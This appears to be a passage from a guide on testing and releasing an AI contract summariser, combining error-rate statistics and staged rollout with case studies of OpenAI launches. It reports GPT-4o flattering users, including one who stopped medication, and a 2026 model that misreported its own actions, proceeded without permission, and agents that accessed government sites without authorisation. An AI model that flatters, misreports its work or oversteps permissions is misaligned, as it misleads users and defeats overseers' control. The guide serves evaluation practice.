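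$$u_i \le L_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

For the preference test, the lower end of the interval has to be above 50%.

The rule uses the interval because an estimate can be low by luck. Suppose the true rate of material errors is 6%, above the limit of 5%. In a sample of 500 summaries, the estimate will still be 5% or lower about one time in five. The upper end of the Wilson interval falls below 5% only if raters find 15 or fewer faulty summaries, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

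Good summarisers can fail under this rule too. One with a true rate of 4% would pass a test on 500 summaries only about 15% of the time, and a test on 2,000 about half the time. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of passing rises from 57% with 500 summaries to nearly 100% with 2,000. A vendor confident in its product therefore has a reason to test more, and the vendor bears the burden of the uncertainty rather than its customers.

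If the whole interval is above the limit, the summariser needs fixing. If the interval includes the limit, the vendor can mark more summaries or restrict use in the meantime, but it can't claim a pass.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar decision when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people.

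*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose between many candidate versions. It kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then gave them to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. One version, known internally as HH, stood out.

| Check before launch | Result for HH |
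|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Either way, OpenAI put good quantitative results ahead of an objection it had not measured, and later called this "the wrong call".

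The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one of the more dangerous replies, which praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

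OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the restored version was more balanced. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback only helps if the older version is acceptable, so a vendor should test that version too.

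OpenAI promised several changes in its longer account:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

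### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, warns that this kind of training may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The results on real traffic are reassuring about obvious flattery but are weaker evidence about anything the scoring overlooks. The same applies to a contract vendor that trains its summariser on its own checker's verdicts. In October 2025 OpenAI added more test sets, including one for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

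A release in August 2026 again involved conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an update to ChatGPT, describes a test where simulated users held long, difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies during online experiments, and promised to monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy between the two results. This decision is easier to defend than the one in 2025, since the online experiments measured the harmful behaviour itself and not just what users liked. However, OpenAI didn't state how large an increase those experiments could have detected, which matters a lot when the behaviour is rare.

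The following month, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

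Here OpenAI did not let an improvement in one area offset a failure in another. It is hard to tell whether the promises of 2025 were the reason. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and that the whole industry was under pressure to slow down.

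### When reviewers object

Suppose the contract vendor's new summariser wins its preference test, but one of the lawyers who mark summaries complains that they "make leaving sound too easy". The managers may have preferred the summaries because they make leaving sound easy, so the experience with GPT-4o is a good reason to take the complaint seriously.

The vendor can test the complaint by asking the lawyer for examples, agreeing on what would count as an error, and drawing 100 new contracts in which cancellation depends on a condition. If 12 of the summaries leave out the condition, the failure rate for such contracts is 12%, with an interval of 7% to 20%, and the lawyer was right. If none do, the rate is probably below 3%, and the vendor can release the summariser with more confidence.

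But if anyone can stop a release because it feels wrong, the engineers can't know what to fix, and a reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar style can keep a better product from customers indefinitely. The GPT-4o story also leads people to trust such impressions too much, because they remember the warning that proved correct. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. A reasonable compromise is to let any reviewer delay a release for a fixed period, such as two weeks, while the vendor runs a test. Then one named person decides.

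That person shouldn't be paid for sales or for meeting launch dates, and shouldn't be able to change the pass marks after seeing the results. Outsiders could not tell who had approved the GPT-4o update or what threshold it had to meet, and Georgetown Law listed both among its open questions. The contract vendor can answer such questions with a short record of each objection, kept even if the release goes ahead:

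> On 20 November 2026, R. Shah, a contract lawyer, objected to release because summaries of contracts with exit fees make leaving sound free, as with contracts 112, 287 and 401. Shah would withdraw the objection if a test of 100 such contracts found at most two errors. M. Osei decided to exclude contracts with exit fees until that test is complete.

A year later, the vendor can go through these records and see whose objections predicted real errors.

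### The decision on the contract summariser

| Condition | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the current model | Above 50% | 62% (57% to 67%) | Met |
| Material errors | At most 5% | 6% (4.2% to 8.4%) | Not met |
| Severe errors | At most 0.1% | About 0.2% | Not met |

The summariser fails two of its three conditions, so the vendor can't release it to everyone. The result on material errors is uncertain because the interval includes 5%. The one on severe errors is clearer because even the low end of the interval for amended contracts puts the total above the limit.

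Blocking amended contracts removes the only known cause of severe errors, but the vendor still has to check a new sample of about 3,000 summaries of other contracts, drawn from all 40 customers, and find no severe errors. The vendor can use the same sample to decide whether material errors are rare enough. The upper end of the interval is below 5% if raters find material errors in at most 126 of the 3,000 summaries (4.2%).

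While its raters work through the 3,000, the vendor can run the pilot with two customers and 300 unamended contracts to see how the product works in practice. Managers still decide before they open each summary.

The other 38 customers keep the current model, which may be no better. If the vendor tests it and finds material errors in 9% of its summaries, the rule arguably harms these customers by denying them the model with a 6% error rate, and switching would be sensible. But neither model would be good enough for managers who never open the contract, so the vendor would still have to block amended contracts, tell customers both error rates, and stop describing either model as suitable for use without checking.

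### Releasing in stages

If the summariser passes the test on 3,000 summaries, the vendor can increase its use gradually.

| Stage | Customers | Summaries a month | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2 | 300 | Managers check every summary after deciding |
| Early release | 4 | About 4,750 | Raters check 200 at random, and all that customers report |
| Wider release | 20 | About 23,750 | The same |
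| Full release, still without amended contracts | 40 | About 47,500 | The same |

Releasing the model in stages limits the damage from an error that the tests missed. If severe errors occur in 1 in 1,000 summaries, there would be about 5 in a month of early release and 47 or 48 in a month of full release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying and business users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days would be too short for testing a model that summarises contracts, because a manager may not discover a wrong notice period until the contract has renewed. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend because they could see it in the replies. Each stage should last at least a month or two, and raters need to look for errors without waiting for complaints.

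**Stopping rules.** The pilot stops at a single severe error. If severe errors occur in 1 summary in 250, a pilot of 300 summaries has a 70% chance of revealing at least one. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, half the vendor's limit, the chance of stopping is 14%, which is acceptable. The same rule would stop almost any full release within a month, so the later stages need a rule based on the error rate. The vendor might stop if raters and customers together confirm more severe errors in a month than a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce. It might also stop immediately if they find two with the same cause.

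Going back to an older version doesn't correct the summaries that customers already have. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed the users who received GPT-4o's flattering replies. The contract vendor should record which version produced each summary, so it can tell customers which contracts to reread.

**Monitoring.** Raters mark 200 randomly chosen summaries a month, which takes about 50 hours of work at 15 minutes per summary. Suppose 4% of summaries normally contain material errors, or 8 in 200, and the vendor investigates whenever raters find 14 or more. If the rate stayed at 4%, the vendor would investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If it doubled to 8%, the vendor would have about a three in four chance of investigating in the first month. A sample this small will usually miss severe errors, so the vendor also reruns its collection of known failures every month and gives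 managers an easy way to report a wrong summary.

### When to test again

| What changes | What the vendor repeats |
|---|---|
| The model | Every test, including the accuracy of the automatic checker |
| The prompt, meaning the instructions given to the model | The error rates on a new random sample, and all known failures |
| The type of customer or document | The error rates on a sample from the new group |

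A vendor that rents a general model may not notice the first kind of change. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 distinguishes July and August versions of the same named model, which different products used at the same time. It also gives scores for GPT-5.5 Instant at launch and after updates in May and June. On difficult prompts about gore, the share of acceptable answers rose from 60% to 80% and then to 83%. On hateful content, it was 100% at launch and in May, but 96.5% in June. The contract vendor should therefore ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and test any replacement before switching.

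Even a prompt change that seems small justifies a test. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Adding a line such as "Keep summaries under 150 words" could easily cause the model to omit the renewal clause from hundreds of summaries.

Each new kind of customer needs its own sample too. If the vendor signs its first hospital, it might mark summaries of 200 of the hospital's contracts before letting managers there rely on the model.

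### A one-page report for customers

Customers need results that a purchasing manager can read in a few minutes. The vendor's report before the pilot might look like this.

| Contract summariser, version 4.1 | Test report, 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Status** | Pilot with two customers. Not ready for general use. |
| **Intended use** | Helping purchasing managers decide whether to renew or cancel a supplier contract |
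| **Documents tested** | 500 contracts drawn at random from all 40 customers' uploads, August to October 2026. A separate test used 250 amended contracts and 250 others. |
| **Material error** | A false, distorted or missing statement that could change what the manager does |
| **Severe error** | A material error likely to cause serious loss, such as a missing five-year purchase commitment |
| **Material errors found** | 30 of 500 summaries, or 6% (95% interval 4.2% to 8.4%). Our limit is 5%. Not met. |
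| **Severe errors, amended contracts** | 10 of 250, or 4% (2.2% to 7.2%) |
| **Severe errors, other contracts** | 0 of 250. The true rate could be as high as 1.2%. |
| **Severe errors overall** | About 0.2%. Our limit is 0.1%. Not met. |
| **Known failures** | Summaries may give terms that an amendment has replaced. |
| **Exclusions** | Amended contracts. Our software rejects them but may miss some, so check for amendments yourself. |
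| **What to do** | Read the contract and decide before you open the summary. |
| **Valid until** | We change the model or its instructions, or 31 May 2027 if earlier |

The report leaves out the 62% win rate because a customer could mistake it for accuracy. It gives counts as well as percentages so that readers can check the intervals. It also defines its terms, as Texas required Pieces Technologies to do.

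OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 is a useful comparison, though it covers a general chatbot. It states its date and the model version, and gives both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. OpenAI also discloses that it chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't reflect typical use and a business can't use them to estimate how many errors its staff will meet. The main finding, that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, helps a buyer choose between the two models but doesn't show whether either is good enough for contracts.

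The report's tables of safety scores lack intervals and sample sizes, which makes small changes hard to interpret. On extremism, for example, the score fell from 0.943 to 0.906, and OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. Both scores would fit a set of only 53 prompts. In that case, the drop would be two more bad answers, and the interval around the new score would run from 0.80 to 0.96. The contract vendor can avoid this problem by printing counts, such as "48 of 53".

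OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026), a short numbered list of the main safety points for GPT-6 Astra, alongside a much longer technical document. The contract vendor could likewise give customers its one-page report and provide the marking rules, sampling method and full results to those who want them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated list of changes. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The contract vendor's report needs a similar list. If a pilot customer finds a severe error in an ordinary contract, the vendor should add it to the report that week and send the new version to every customer who has the old one.
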